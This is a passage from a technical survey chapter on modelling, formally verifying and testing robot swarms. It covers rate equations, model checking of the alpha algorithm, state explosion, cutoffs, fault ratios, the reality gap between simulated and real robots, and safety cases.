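The stick-pulling equations describe average behavior, so they can miss a deadlock. If four robots work on four sticks and never let go until help arrives, the equations give a steady state in which 26% of the robots are searching at any time and the work continues. In an actual run, each robot eventually holds a different stick, none is left to help, and the work stops for good. Ruling out a deadlock takes an exhaustive proof because, as Lerman and colleagues caution, such models describe typical results and offer little insight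 into worst cases.

Delays violate the assumption in simple rate equations that a robot's next move depends only on its present state. If a robot lets go of a stick after a fixed time, its next move also depends on how long it has been gripping. The equations must then include the swarm's state at earlier times, and their solutions can oscillate before they settle. Abeywickrama and colleagues left timeouts out of the rate equations for their cloakroom swarm. Robots that learn or plan violate the assumption even more, since their behaviour depends on much more of their past.

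Many of these errors come from details of the robots. In *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (2025), robots collectively choose between two options. Basic rate equations matched the simulated swarm only qualitatively, but equations adapted to the robots came close to the actual numbers.

### Noisy sensors

Hindes, Stantchev and colleagues (2025), in *Target-density formation in swarms with stochastic sensing and dynamics*, calculated how sensor errors limit a swarm's ability to spread over an area in a given pattern. They divided the area into patches and gave every agent a map of the target densities. At random moments, an agent estimates the densities of its own patch and one neighbouring patch. It moves there if the neighbouring patch seems to be further below its target than its own.

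Let s be the error in comparing two patches, as a fraction of the average density. If the agents don't collide, the formula for the error that remains in the long run is

E = 1 / (1 + 4/(s√(2π)))²,

where E is the mean squared error divided by the variance of the target pattern. A comparison error of 50% leaves E at 5.7%, and a comparison error of 10% leaves it at 0.35%. The derivation assumes a pattern with only gentle variations, but simulated swarms of 10,000 to 1,000,000 agents on 3,600 patches followed the formula for a more varied one too, as long as the sensors were not too precise.

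Better sensors stopped helping once sensor error fell below a certain level. With 10,000 agents there are fewer than three per patch, and a patch cannot hold a fraction of an agent, so some error remains however good the sensors are. For patterns made of separate patches, this minimum error is on average inversely proportional to the square of the number of agents, so using ten times as many agents reduces it a hundredfold.

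When the target pattern was complex and agents in the same patch often pushed each other out, these collisions kept the error from falling further, however good the sensors were. The results come entirely from equations and simulations that assume one simple kind of sensor error and agents that all know the full target.

### Physics-informed models

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms*, go further by training the robots to follow a macroscopic model. Their system, PhySwarm, describes the density ρ of robots in each phase of a task, such as exploring or returning home:

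∂ρ/∂t = −∇·(uρ) + ∇·(D∇ρ) + R.

The first term describes robots moving in a direction u, for instance towards food. The second describes them spreading out from crowded places, with strength D. R is the rate at which robots switch into the phase minus the rate at which they switch out of it.

A neural network on each robot uses only local observations to set the strengths of these three processes from moment to moment. Training rewards the network for doing the task and penalizes it when the swarm's density departs from the rate equation. The robots therefore learn to match the equation, whereas modelers normally have to fit the equation to the robots. Lerman, Galstyan and Hogg had already suggested designing agents to match a model's assumptions so that its predictions would hold.

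Jin and colleagues tested PhySwarm on three tasks in simulation, then checked the main behaviours on e-pucks, small wheeled robots common in laboratories. In the first task, the robots carried food to a nest along trails they had built up. In the second, they squeezed through a narrow corridor and formed a circle again on the other side. In the third, they searched for a target while some of them formed a radio relay back to base. PhySwarm outperformed both a hand-written controller and versions of itself with fixed strengths in each task. When some robots failed during simulated runs, food collection slowed but continued, the circle was distorted but recovered, and the relay stayed connected.

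The team also measured how far the swarm's density differed from the density implied by the learned settings. The gap stayed bounded but widened temporarily when the robots changed phase or reorganised after failures. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the density estimates become less reliable for very small, sparse or fragmented swarms. PhySwarm's predictions are therefore least reliable in some situations where an operator would most want them.

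### Finding a rule for a wanted outcome

All these models calculate an outcome from a rule. A developer usually has the inverse problem of finding a rule that produces the specified outcome.

Developers can sometimes solve the equations backwards, starting from the outcome they want and finding the robot settings that produce it. In the stick-pulling experiment, the developer has to choose how long a robot should wait for help. A robot that lets go too soon is gone before help arrives, but if every robot waits too long, none is left to help. In the model, output is highest when half the robots are searching and half are gripping. For four sticks, the formula of Lerman and colleagues gives a best waiting time of about 18 seconds with two robots and 31 seconds with four. Above roughly 1.5 robots per stick, no finite waiting time is best, and a robot should hold on until help comes.

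This works because the rule is already complete except for one number. The equations don't provide new states or kinds of interaction. PhySwarm automates more of the search, but people still have to choose its phases, the permitted switches between them, the forces that can act on the robots and the rewards.

Many different rules may also produce the wanted outcome. Joining and leaving rates of 0.02 and 0.005 put 80% of the robots in the cluster, and so do rates of 0.2 and 0.05, but the swarm takes ten times as long to recover from a disturbance at the lower rates. A developer who specifies only the percentage has no reason to prefer one pair over the other. Other outcomes may be impossible under any rule of the chosen kind, like the complex patterns that colliding agents could not form even with perfect sensors.

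Even when the model yields suitable rates, a developer can't set them directly in a robot. A joining rate depends on the robot's speed and sensor range and on the size of the arena, and it may change on real hardware because of the reality gap.

Searching for the best rule also tends to find cases where the model is wrong. Suppose a developer uses the 2008 model of the alpha algorithm to choose a threshold at which no robot loses contact with all the others. The model predicts no lost robots at α = 10 or α = 15, so both look safe, but some robots lost contact at those settings in simulation.

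## Proving that local rules give the required outcome

Model checking can rule out a rare sequence of moves that strands a robot, which rate equations and simulations cannot do, but only in a model that a computer can examine completely. The software automatically searches all behaviours of the model for one that breaks a stated property. If it finds one, it prints a counterexample that the designer can replay step by step. If the search finishes without finding one, the property holds in every run of the model.

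### The alpha algorithm on a grid

Dixon and colleagues applied the model checker NuSMV to the alpha algorithm, in which a robot turns back when it has too few neighbours. NuSMV needs a finite model, so they replaced open ground with a small grid, mostly between 5 by 5 and 8 by 8 squares. The grid wraps round, so a robot that leaves at the north edge reappears at the south. Each square holds at most one robot, which moves one square at a time and can reach the eight surrounding squares by radio. The robots follow the simplified rule from the 2005 specification, with four headings, two modes (forward and coherence) and an α of 1. The model adds only that a robot sidesteps, backs up or waits when another is in its way.

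The team checked □◇connected(i) for every robot i, meaning that no robot ever loses contact for good. This is weaker than Winfield and colleagues' property 1, which requires moments when all the robots have a neighbour at once, so any run that violates the team's property also violates property 1. Both properties could hold in a swarm that had split into pairs, but the team checked only two or three robots, which are too few to split that way.

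The search has four steps:

1. List the starting states. A joint state gives the square, heading and mode of every robot, and the search starts from every arrangement in which the robots are in contact.
2. Work out every joint state that could come next. A random turn leads to two, because the model includes both the left and the right turn.
3. Repeat until no new joint states appear.
4. Look for a loop of joint states that the swarm can repeat forever while some robot stays out of contact. The model has finitely many joint states, so if any endless run breaks the property, there is a run that does so by entering such a loop.

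The model also has to fix which robot moves when. Dixon and colleagues tried four assumptions:

| Timing | Who moves | Two robots | Three robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair asynchrony | Any robot at any moment, as long as each keeps getting turns | fails | fails |
| Non-strict turn-taking | Each robot once per round, in any order | fails | fails |
| Strict turn-taking | Each robot once per round, in a fixed order | fails | fails |
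| Synchrony | All robots at once | holds | fails |

Dixon and colleagues settled on synchrony, although they had expected fair asynchrony to be the most realistic choice because real robots have no common clock. Their robots drive at nearly the same speed and check for neighbours several times per step, so two robots that lose each other react almost together. Fair asynchrony allows one robot to make hundreds of moves while another stands still, which real robots do not do. This is partly why, in one of the team's counterexamples, two robots can lose contact and then drive west and south forever.

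That argument is reasonable, but the team made it after seeing the failures, and the only success in the table depends on it. The failure with three robots is much better supported, because it occurs under all four assumptions.

In the synchronous counterexample, robots A and B drive north, one behind the other, while C starts beside A and drives south. After one step, C is two rows behind A and out of range. C turns round and follows, but all three robots move at the same speed, so it stays two rows behind forever. A and B still have each other as neighbours, so neither turns back. This cannot happen with only two robots, because they lose each other at the same time and both turn back.

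Dixon and colleagues then tried to repair the algorithm, but doubling the radio range to two squares did not help. With α raised to 2, all three robots could end up driving in the same direction, each looking for a second neighbour that it never found. The team traced these failures to a weakness that Nembrini had already described, where only one radio link connects a robot or group to the rest of the swarm. He developed the later beta algorithm, which is based on shared neighbours, to address this weakness. The model checker therefore confirmed a known flaw, but it also supplied exact starting positions for reproducing it. When the team entered these positions into a separate simulation, they could observe the same kind of run each time.

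A small grid is often enough to establish a failure. Dixon and colleagues proved that, when robots act synchronously, a counterexample extends to every larger grid if the robots would have had the same contacts on an infinite one. A success on a small grid may not hold on a larger one, because on a wrapped grid a robot that drives away from the group can meet it again from the other side. In *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours*, the property holds for three robots on 2 by 2, 3 by 3 and 4 by 4 grids but fails on a 5 by 5 grid. On a wrapped 3 by 3 grid, every square touches every other, so robots with a one-square radio range cannot lose contact.

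### State explosion

One robot on a 5 by 5 grid has 25 positions, 4 headings and 2 modes, which makes 200 states. Each additional robot multiplies the number of joint states by 200. This growth is known as state explosion:

| Robots | Joint states, 5 by 5 grid | Joint states, 8 by 8 grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 512 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 262,144 |
| 3 | 8 million | 134 million |
| 4 | 1.6 billion | 69 billion |
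| 10 | 10²³ | 10²⁷ |

Keeping track of turns increases these numbers. Non-strict turn-taking multiplies the figures for three robots by 21, which gives 2.8 billion states on the larger grid. For ten robots on the smaller grid, a computer that examined a billion states per second would need more than three million years.

Actual searches do better than this, because a swarm cannot reach every joint state and NuSMV stores large sets of states in compressed form. Even so, some of the three-robot checks took several hours, while most of the two-robot checks took less than two minutes.

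**Relative encoding.** If the whole swarm shifts two squares east or turns 90°, every robot keeps the same neighbours. *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* uses this by fixing one robot at the origin, facing north, and recording the others relative to it. When this reference robot moves forward, the model shifts all the others one square south instead.

The model no longer needs the reference robot's position and heading, so an 8 by 8 grid has 256 times fewer joint states. In practice the reduction was 128 times, because the model has an extra variable for random choices. For three robots on a 6 by 6 grid, checking time fell from almost 10 hours to 7 minutes. The largest grid the team could check with three robots grew from 8 by 8 to 16 by 16.

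The reduction is the same factor for any number of robots. On a 5 by 5 grid, it divides the number of joint states by 100, but each additional robot multiplies that number by 200, so ten robots would still have about 10²¹ joint states. With four robots on a 6 by 6 grid, the check did not finish within the five-day limit. The team did find a counterexample after restricting the starting positions. This proves the property false for the unrestricted case too, because the property fails if any run from a permitted start violates it.

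Relative encoding also requires identical robots and surroundings that look the same from every square. A cloakroom with a fire exit does not meet the second condition. To check a rule about the exit, the model would have to record where the exit lies relative to the reference robot, which would restore most of the information the method removed.

**Counting.** In *Verifying Properties of Robot Swarms*, Dixon describes a much larger reduction in model size from work with Savas Konur and Michael Fisher. Their robots search for food, grab it, deposit it in a nest, return home if they find none, and rest. The model records only how many robots are in each of these five states, as the master equation does, and the program PRISM calculates probabilities from it. Leaving timers aside, ten robots have 1,001 possible combinations of counts instead of 9.8 million joint states, and a hundred robots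 have 4.6 million instead of about 10⁷⁰.

The team could then check statements such as "if the swarm has more than n robots, its average energy exceeds E within t steps", where food adds energy and searching for it uses energy. They explored different settings with PRISM's simulation mode, which samples runs instead of checking all of them, so these results are estimates and not proofs.

Counting discards the identity and position of every robot, and this model also leaves out collision avoidance, so it cannot show that each robot eventually gets home or that no two robots collide. Counting would not have made the alpha algorithm manageable either, because with 200 states per robot, ten robots still have about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ combinations of counts. The method works when each robot has only a few states, which usually means leaving out its position.

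### Proof for every number of robots

Operators add robots to a swarm and lose others to breakdowns, so a proof for exactly three robots has limited use. Parameterised verification means proving that a property holds for any number of robots.

A theorem prover can sometimes show that local rules give the required outcome by reasoning about an arbitrary robot. In *Deductive verification of simple foraging robotic behaviours*, Behdenna, Dixon and Fisher wrote the foraging robots' program as formulas in temporal logic, added the negation of the property they wanted, and proved the property by having the prover derive a contradiction. The method can handle arbitrarily many robots, but proofs were difficult with even a few pieces of food, and the formulas leave out location and avoidance. The team also had to add formulas that exclude unwanted runs, such as one in which a robot rests in the nest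 forever, so a proof that uses these formulas assumes that robots leave the nest rather than showing that they will.

No algorithm can solve the problem for all swarms. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that it is undecidable, which means that no procedure gives a correct yes or no in every case. The difficulty is that a swarm can serve as the memory of a computer:

1. Take any computer program. Design robots that each store one symbol, so that n robots can run the program for as long as it needs no more than n symbols.
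2. Make a robot switch on a light if the program stops.
3. Ask whether any swarm, however large, will ever switch on the light.

A model checker can determine whether the light stays off in a swarm of any given size. The light stays off at every size only if the program never stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops. The theorem does not rule out proofs about a particular swarm or a restricted class of swarms.

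A **cutoff** is a number of robots, c, such that checking a property on any larger swarm gives the same result as checking it on a swarm of c robots. Once a cutoff is known, checking the sizes up to c is enough to cover all sizes. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, search for cutoffs with a single abstract model that represents swarms of every size. The model keeps full detail for the few robots that the property refers to. For the rest, it records only which states contain at least one robot, so when a robot leaves a state, the model allows both that others remain there and that none do.

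The abstract model therefore includes every run of every real swarm, plus some runs that no real swarm could produce. If the property holds in the abstract model, it holds for swarms of every size. If it fails, the failing run may be one of the impossible ones. The software then compares the abstract model with real swarms of increasing size until it finds one that can reproduce all the relevant abstract behaviour. That swarm's size is a cutoff. Some swarms have no cutoff, in which case the search may never end.

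For the alpha algorithm on a 5 by 5 grid, the abstract model failed, and after about nine minutes the software found a cutoff of 3. The connectedness property held for two robots but failed for three, and the cutoff means it also fails for every larger swarm. Checking three robots took 15 seconds. Without the cutoff, the team would have had to keep checking larger swarms. The check for five robots took 197 seconds, and the check for seven ran out of time.

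As with any strict property, the verdict does not show how likely a failing run is. In this model, all the robots start in the same square and pick a heading. In the counterexample, two robots drive east and the third drives west. If all headings are equally likely, the chance that all but one robot pick the same heading and the other picks the opposite one is 19% with three robots, about 1 in 26,000 with ten, and about 1 in 10²² with forty. These figures do not give the total risk, because robots can also get lost in other ways.

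Lomuscio and Pirovano's *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* extends the approach to probabilistic swarms. The general verification problem is undecidable for these swarms too, and the paper's procedure does not always reach an answer.

**Thresholds for one property.** A cutoff has to work for every property of a given form. In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio ask only whether there is a swarm size from which one particular property always holds. This suits emergent behaviour, which may appear only once a swarm is large enough. For a restricted class of swarms, their procedure is sound and complete: it always finishes, and its answer is always correct.

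The class is narrow. The arena is finite, all the robots move at once, and each robot has finitely many states. A robot can react to which actions its neighbours perform, but not to how many neighbours perform each one. An extra robot can therefore copy an existing one, in the same square and with the same moves, without affecting anyone else. Every run of a small swarm then has an equivalent in each larger swarm, so adding robots can only add behaviours. The procedure uses this in four steps:

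1. Build an abstract model that tracks a few robots in full and, for the rest, only which states contain at least one robot.
2. Unfold its runs into a tree, and cut off each branch once it has repeated a cycle often enough that further repeats cannot affect the property.
3. Count how many robots are needed to make every branch happen. All swarms of at least this size give the same verdict on the property.
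4. Check one swarm of that size with an ordinary model checker.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio worked this out for a simplified version of Beta on a 5 by 5 arena. The property was that every robot knows it will eventually become permanently connected to every other robot, where a robot "knows" something if it is true in every situation the robot cannot distinguish from its own. The calculation gave a size of 16. They report that a model checker would return false for 16 robots, so the property fails for every swarm of 16 or more. Beta was designed to repair alpha, but this version does not guarantee a permanent single group at any of those sizes.

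The result is less useful in practice than "every swarm of 16 or more" suggests. Kouvaros and Lomuscio had not yet built software to run the procedure. The arena also stays the same size as the swarm grows, and the copying argument works only if robots can share a square. If each square held only one robot, the arena would be full at 25. A real swarm spreads over more ground as it grows, so the threshold would have to be recalculated for each larger arena.

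### Faulty robots

These proofs assume that every robot follows its program. *Verifying Fault-Tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2017) adds faulty behaviours to the robots' common program, then checks whether a property holds for swarms of all sizes as long as the ratio of faulty to working robots stays below a limit. It finds such a limit for the alpha algorithm. *Symbolic Synthesis of Fault-Tolerance Ratios in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Lomuscio and Pirovano) presents a way to calculate the highest tolerable ratio automatically and tries it on several swarm algorithms.

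Stating a guarantee as a ratio of faulty to working robots is useful because an operator can compare it with a known failure rate. Suppose a proof holds with up to one faulty robot for every four working ones. A swarm of 20 can then have four faulty robots. If each robot has a 10% chance of developing a fault, independently of the others, more than four will be faulty in about 4% of missions, and the proof does not cover those missions. The ratio can also change during a mission. If four robots are faulty and five working ones leave to recharge, only 11 working robots remain, so the swarm exceeds the limit even though no more robots have failed.

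Such a limit makes sense only for a property that the swarm satisfies when all its robots work. Connectedness in the 2015 alpha model fails even without faults, so the limit does not apply to it. The proof also covers only the kinds of fault that the model includes.

### Proving the parts separately

Large systems usually combine several tasks, and a model of all of them together can be too big to check. *Compositional Design, Implementation, and Verification of Swarms* (Furbach, Clorius and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to verify each part separately and then combine the parts. The swarms are software agents that coordinate by exchanging records of events. Each machine keeps its own log, keeps working while disconnected, and passes on its events when it can.

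In one warehouse example, a transport vehicle requests a part, a forklift reports where it has delivered it, and the vehicle confirms the pickup. Between requests, a door may close for the night. A protocol specifies the permitted order of these events, and software derives a separate program outline for each role. The resulting guarantee, called eventual fidelity, is that once every event has reached every machine, all the machines agree on which events count, and those events form a sequence that the protocol permits. This holds for any number of vehicles, forklifts and doors.

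Eventual fidelity applies to the machines' records, not their movements. If two forklifts answer the same request, every machine eventually accepts the report that comes first in an agreed order and ignores the other. The logs then match, but the second forklift has already driven an unneeded part to a pickup point. A disagreement could still cause a collision before the messages arrive, so eventual fidelity cannot replace a safety property.

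The new method connects protocols through the roles they share. For example, a factory protocol, in which an assembly robot builds a car from the delivered part, shares the transport vehicle with the warehouse protocol. The combined protocol can be exponentially larger than its parts, so the algorithm uses the separate protocols to decide which types of event each role must follow. For combinations with about 100,000 transitions, this took roughly 0.01 seconds, compared with 10 seconds for a method that builds the whole combination. However, the algorithm makes roles follow more events than necessary. In tests on 454 randomly generated sets of protocols, the average role followed 29.9% of event types, compared with 22.4% under the exact method.

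Combining two correct protocols can also remove behaviour without any error message. In an example from Furbach and colleagues, the factory protocol requires the vehicle to confirm a pickup before requesting the part, while the warehouse protocol requires the opposite order. No delivery can satisfy both, so the combined protocol permits only the closing of the door. Machines that never move a part would still comply with it. Developers can catch the mistake by checking that every step they need is still possible in the combined protocol.

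### What "verified" leaves out

Anyone who hears that a swarm is "verified" should ask which property someone proved, for how many robots and in what model. The proofs in this chapter leave out different parts of a real deployment:

| Proof | Motion | Radio | Hardware faults | Match with the robots' code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha algorithm, two or three robots | whole squares, four headings | every message in range arrives | none | people wrote the model by hand |
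| Foraging robots, by counting | no positions | no messages | none | people wrote the model by hand |
| Alpha and Beta, any number of robots | whole squares, which robots can share | every message in range arrives | only in the later work on fault ratios | people wrote the model by hand |
| Swarm protocols | none, only events | delays allowed if every event arrives in the end | not modelled, though machines can share a role | software compares the code's events with the protocol |

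**Continuous motion.** The three-robot counterexample needs A and B to keep exactly the same heading forever. This is easy in a model with only four headings, but the headings of real robots always differ slightly. Winfield and colleagues used a speed of 0.15 metres per second and a radio range of 2 metres in 2008. At those values, if A and B start side by side with headings 1° apart, they separate by 2.6 millimetres per second. They lose contact after about 13 minutes, when they have driven 115 metres, and only then turn back. C's permanent isolation is therefore an artefact of the grid, but C could still be alone for a long time. A grid model can also miss failures that occur only at angles or distances between the permitted ones.

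Some researchers keep continuous change in the model, as in *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022), which combines it with sudden switches between modes. In one set of tests, the search verified one and two robots at all nine settings, but with three robots it had not finished after 60 seconds at any of them. At one setting, the search tree for two robots had 18 nodes, while the unfinished tree for three had more than 12,000. A longer run might have succeeded, but this evidence suggests that state explosion occurs with even fewer robots in continuous models than in grid models.

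**Radio loss.** A single lost message can break the one positive result for the alpha algorithm, the proof for two robots. Suppose robots A and B drive north side by side in the synchronous model, and A misses one of B's broadcasts. A turns round and drives south while B continues north, so after one step they are two squares apart. B now has no neighbour either, so it turns round and follows A. Both then drive south at the same speed, two squares apart, and never regain contact. The proof requires both robots to notice a loss of contact at the same moment, which doesn't happen when only one of them misses a message. Dixon notes that the alpha model ignores such uncertainty, including unreliable reception near the edge of the radio range.

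**Hardware faults.** A robot whose wheels have stopped is usually less of a problem for the alpha algorithm than one whose radio has failed. If the stopped robot's radio still works, its neighbours can detect it and return to it. A robot with a dead transmitter keeps driving, but the other robots no longer count it. A proof that includes one of these faults does not show how the swarm behaves under the other.

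Two careful models of the same algorithm can disagree. Dixon and colleagues found that connectedness fails under strict turn-taking, with two robots on a 5 by 5 grid and α set to 1. *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* reports the opposite result from a newer model, which uses a different rule for random turns. The paper says that whether either model is wrong still needs to be investigated.

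Written descriptions can also differ from the models they describe. Kouvaros and Lomuscio give α as 2 in their alpha experiment, yet they report that the property holds for two robots, where each robot can have at most one neighbour. The result fits an α of 1. In their description of Beta, a robot turns back if fewer than β of its neighbours can still detect a robot that it has lost. They set β to 0, so robots that followed this wording would never turn back, because no count is below 0. The model may well use "at most β". An assessor needs the model file to find out, because the verdict applies to that file.

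Software by Furbach and colleagues narrows this gap by reading a machine's program and comparing the events the program sends and accepts with the protocol. It does not check what the program does between those events, so a forklift program could pass, report the correct pickup point and still drive to the wrong one.

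## Testing in simulation and on real robots

A proof applies to a model, so anyone who deploys a swarm also needs evidence that the real robots behave as the model predicts. Simulations can be run thousands of times but omit some of the physics. Trials with real robots include all of it, but they are slow and expensive. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016) proposed using several such methods on the same system, both to verify it (check it against its specification) and to validate it (check that it is fit for its real job), and comparing the results. Its example was one robot handing an object to a person. Abeywickrama and colleagues later applied the approach to their cloakroom swarm.

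### Four levels of one cloakroom

Five robots search a room 3.7 metres square for three carriers, the platforms that hold people's belongings, and take them to a delivery area. Each run lasts 200 seconds. The forbidden zone in front of the fire exit measures 0.85 by 1.85 metres. The team examined the swarm at four levels:

1. The formal macroscopic model counts the robots in each of six states: searching, picking up, dropping off, and a collision-avoidance state for each of these. PRISM checked about 55 properties of models that the team filled with data from the two simulations.
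2. The low-fidelity simulation covers 1,000 runs. Its robots detect objects perfectly, and carriers disappear once delivered. It supplies the formal model with the robots' states, positions and speeds.
3. The high-fidelity simulation covers 10 runs and adds friction, realistic collisions and noise. It supplies the formal model with positions, and its control code runs unchanged on the real robots.
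4. The real robots completed five trials, while an external camera system recorded their positions.

To turn recordings into a formal model, the team took one sample per simulated second, marked whether a robot was in the forbidden zone, and averaged the runs. They also sorted the probability of each state into five equal bands. The formal level therefore depends partly on the simulations. PRISM searches its model exhaustively, but it cannot find a kind of intrusion that never occurred in the simulations, because the model's information about the zone comes from them.

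The simulations and the real trials all showed robots breaking the fire-exit rule, but the amount varied. The low-fidelity figure below counts one-second steps in the formal model, and the others are averages per run.

| Level | Runs | A robot in the forbidden zone | More than one robot in the zone or the buffer around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-fidelity simulation | 1,000 | 14 of 200 steps | no time given |
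| High-fidelity simulation | 10 | 46 s | 11 s |
| Real robots | 5 | 73 s | 44 s |

A simple estimate supports the shared verdict. The zone takes up 11.5% of the floor, so if five robots were spread evenly and independently, at least one would be in it 46% of the time, or about 91 seconds. Intrusions are therefore a normal result of searching by random walk.

The agreement depends on how strict the rule is. If the rule had allowed a robot in the zone for up to 60 seconds per run, the average high-fidelity run would have passed and the average real run would have failed.

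Abeywickrama and colleagues had expected simulated and physical results to differ, because the robots move randomly and small simulation errors accumulate during a run. They thought averaging over many more trials might narrow the gap, but considered that many physical trials infeasible. With only five trials, they could not tell whether the gap was due to chance or whether the simulator consistently overestimated performance. The cameras also lost sight of robots underneath carriers, once for 22.8 seconds.

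The team did not report correcting the simulator to match the real robots. They proposed a radio beacon at the exit that the robots would avoid, but had not yet tested it. The designers did fix another mismatch, adding the drop-off state to the low-fidelity program after the verification engineers pointed out that it was missing.

The real trials tested only the fire-exit rule. The evidence about the limit on stationary robots comes from the low-fidelity simulation alone.

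### The reality gap

The cloakroom study compared one program across several levels. In automatic design, software searches for a robot program that scores well in simulation. Experiments on automatic design show that the size of the reality gap also depends on the method used to produce the program.

Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2014), in *An Experiment in Automatic Design of Robot Swarms*, compared two such methods:

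- EvoStick evolves a neural network that turns sensor readings into wheel speeds. It starts with 100 random networks, keeps the best 20, replaces the rest with randomly altered copies of those 20, and repeats.
- Vanilla assembles a program from twelve ready-made modules. Six are behaviours, such as moving towards neighbours, and six are conditions for switching between them, such as being on a black floor. The program can have at most four states.

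Five researchers each invented a task for 20 e-pucks without knowing which modules Vanilla used. Each automatic method then had 200,000 simulated runs per task. The researchers also had four hours per task to program the robots by hand. Each wrote freely for one task and used only Vanilla's modules for another. Nobody could adjust a program after seeing it on real robots. The team then ran each program ten times on the e-pucks.

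On the real robots, the people restricted to modules did best overall, followed by Vanilla. EvoStick and the people who wrote freely did significantly worse than both. The freely written programs had scored well in simulation, so the reality gap also affects human programmers.

Modules did not help in every task. When the robots had to spread out while staying connected, Vanilla performed much worse on real robots than in simulation, and EvoStick did better. The extended study, *AutoMoDe-Chocolate* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2015), suggests that performance in this task likely dropped because the robots' distance measurements are imprecise and vary with battery level and lighting. It also introduced Chocolate, which searches the same modules with a better algorithm and outperformed both Vanilla and the restricted human designers.

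In *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, Ligot and Birattari (2022) measured the drop in performance from simulation to real robots for two methods, EvoStick and Chocolate, in two tasks, gathering and foraging. They produced programs by running each method ten times per task with the usual simulator settings and ten times with altered settings, then tested every program once on 20 e-puck robots.

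| Method | Simulator settings | Average drop on real robots | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate (modules) | usual | 29% | 20–38% |
| Chocolate (modules) | altered | 25% | 13–37% |
| EvoStick (neural network) | usual | 81% | 74–88% |
| EvoStick (neural network) | altered | 86% | 80–92% |

More advanced neural methods did not solve the problem. *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues, 2021) tested nine variants on five tasks. The variants performed about as well as Chocolate in simulation, but at most slightly better than a random walk on real robots. Real robots got stuck against walls and each other where simulated ones slipped past. The real robots also differed slightly from one another, which disrupted the orderly circular paths seen in simulation.

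The proposed explanation is overfitting, where the search exploits details of the simulator that don't hold in reality. IRIDIA's *Neuro-evolutionary Robotics*, a press release from the Brussels laboratory behind these experiments, describes a robot that reaches two zones by driving along a curve. If the real curve has a slightly different radius, the robot misses them. A method with a few general-purpose modules can produce fewer behaviours, so it has fewer ways to exploit such details.

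Two results support this explanation. The random walk, which nobody had optimised, performed about the same in simulation and reality, so the simulator was reasonably accurate. The altered settings had predicted real performance better than the usual ones, but designing programs with them did not reduce the drop.

The percentages come from two tasks and one type of robot, so they can't be generalized to all neural networks or modules. *Automatic off-line design of robot swarms* (2023) reports that EvoStick crossed the reality gap better than expected on a different robot, the Mercator. In *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026), the real robots even did better than in simulation on one task, which involved controlling their speed. The real robots had a protective layer, missing from the simulation, that made them slow down and turn away from each other earlier.

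When an assessor compares two programs, the one that does better in simulation may do worse on real robots. Ligot and Birattari collected 1,021 programs that earlier studies had tested on real robots and compared them in 43,520 pairs. The program that scored higher in the simulator used for design was also better on real robots only 47% of the time. Predicted scores were typically off by about five times the real score for neural programs and about a third of the real score for modular ones.

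Testing programs in simulation settings that the design process never used gives a better warning of poor performance on real robots than testing in the design simulator. Ligot and Birattari call such settings a pseudo-reality. When two programs came from different families of methods (neural, modular or human), tests in the study's best pseudo-reality identified the better program 67% of the time, compared with 51% for the design simulator. Within a family, they were right only 46% of the time. Such tests can therefore help screen out fragile designs, but not choose between similar ones.

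### From test results to a safety argument

Test results become a safety argument when someone states which claim each result supports and under which assumptions. Abeywickrama and colleagues organise this work in *AERoS*, which has six stages. The limit on stationary robots shows how a requirement passes through them:

1. Developers describe the swarm, its surroundings and the hazards, such as robots blocking a path.
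2. They turn the hazard into a measurable limit, and a safety engineer reviews it.
3. They decide which conditions the tests must cover, including slopes and each type of fault, and which measurements count as success.
4. They design the local rule and record the reasons for their choices.
5. They choose a verification method. A probabilistic model suits the time robots spend stationary, while tests suit a faulty wheel, whose physics is hard to model.
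6. They test the real swarm in realistic conditions, with a way to shut it all down, and log the differences they expect between the tests and everyday use.

At each stage the developers also fill in an argument pattern, a diagram that links a claim to its evidence. The completed diagrams form the safety case, the document a certifier would examine. For the cloakroom's fire-exit rule, the argument should fail at the fifth stage, because the evidence shows the swarm breaks the rule.

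A certifier could still object to the process. Abeywickrama and colleagues acknowledge that it lacks a complete worked example, and some of the example requirements need more evidence than the team has collected. One requirement is fewer than one high-speed collision per day. If collisions occur independently at a constant rate, it takes three days without a collision to show with 95% confidence that the average is below one per day. The five real trials in the cloakroom study total less than 17 minutes, and the 1,000 simulated runs total 2.3 days.

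Another requirement is that high-speed collisions must rise by less than 0.1% when a tenth of the robots lose communication. At one collision per day, a 0.1% increase is one extra collision in 1,000 days, which no practical test could detect.

A certifier could also ask about people's safety. The robots must slow to less than 0.25 metres per second within 3 metres of a visitor, so they have to know where visitors are. *AERoS* assumes that people carry devices that report their location. The team validated every requirement in simulation except this speed limit. The simulated room copied a laboratory 4 metres square, whereas the intended events have 50 to 10,000 visitors.

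The requirements also need clearer wording. The list contains two limits on stationary robots, 10% and 20%, with no explanation of when the looser one applies.

### Little evidence from the field

In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) surveyed 330 papers that presented new methods for controlling swarms, verifying them or managing their tasks. Only 8% included an outdoor experiment, and only 1%, or about three papers, used more than three aircraft. The papers came from four academic conferences over five years, so the survey does not measure what companies or armed forces have tested.

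In *Towards applied swarm robotics*, Kegeleirs and Birattari (2025) found no reported commercial or industrial deployment of a robot swarm. They also note that laboratory swarms are usually crowded, while many proposed applications would spread robots thinly over a large area. In many foraging experiments, the robots don't carry real objects.

### How many runs a claim needs

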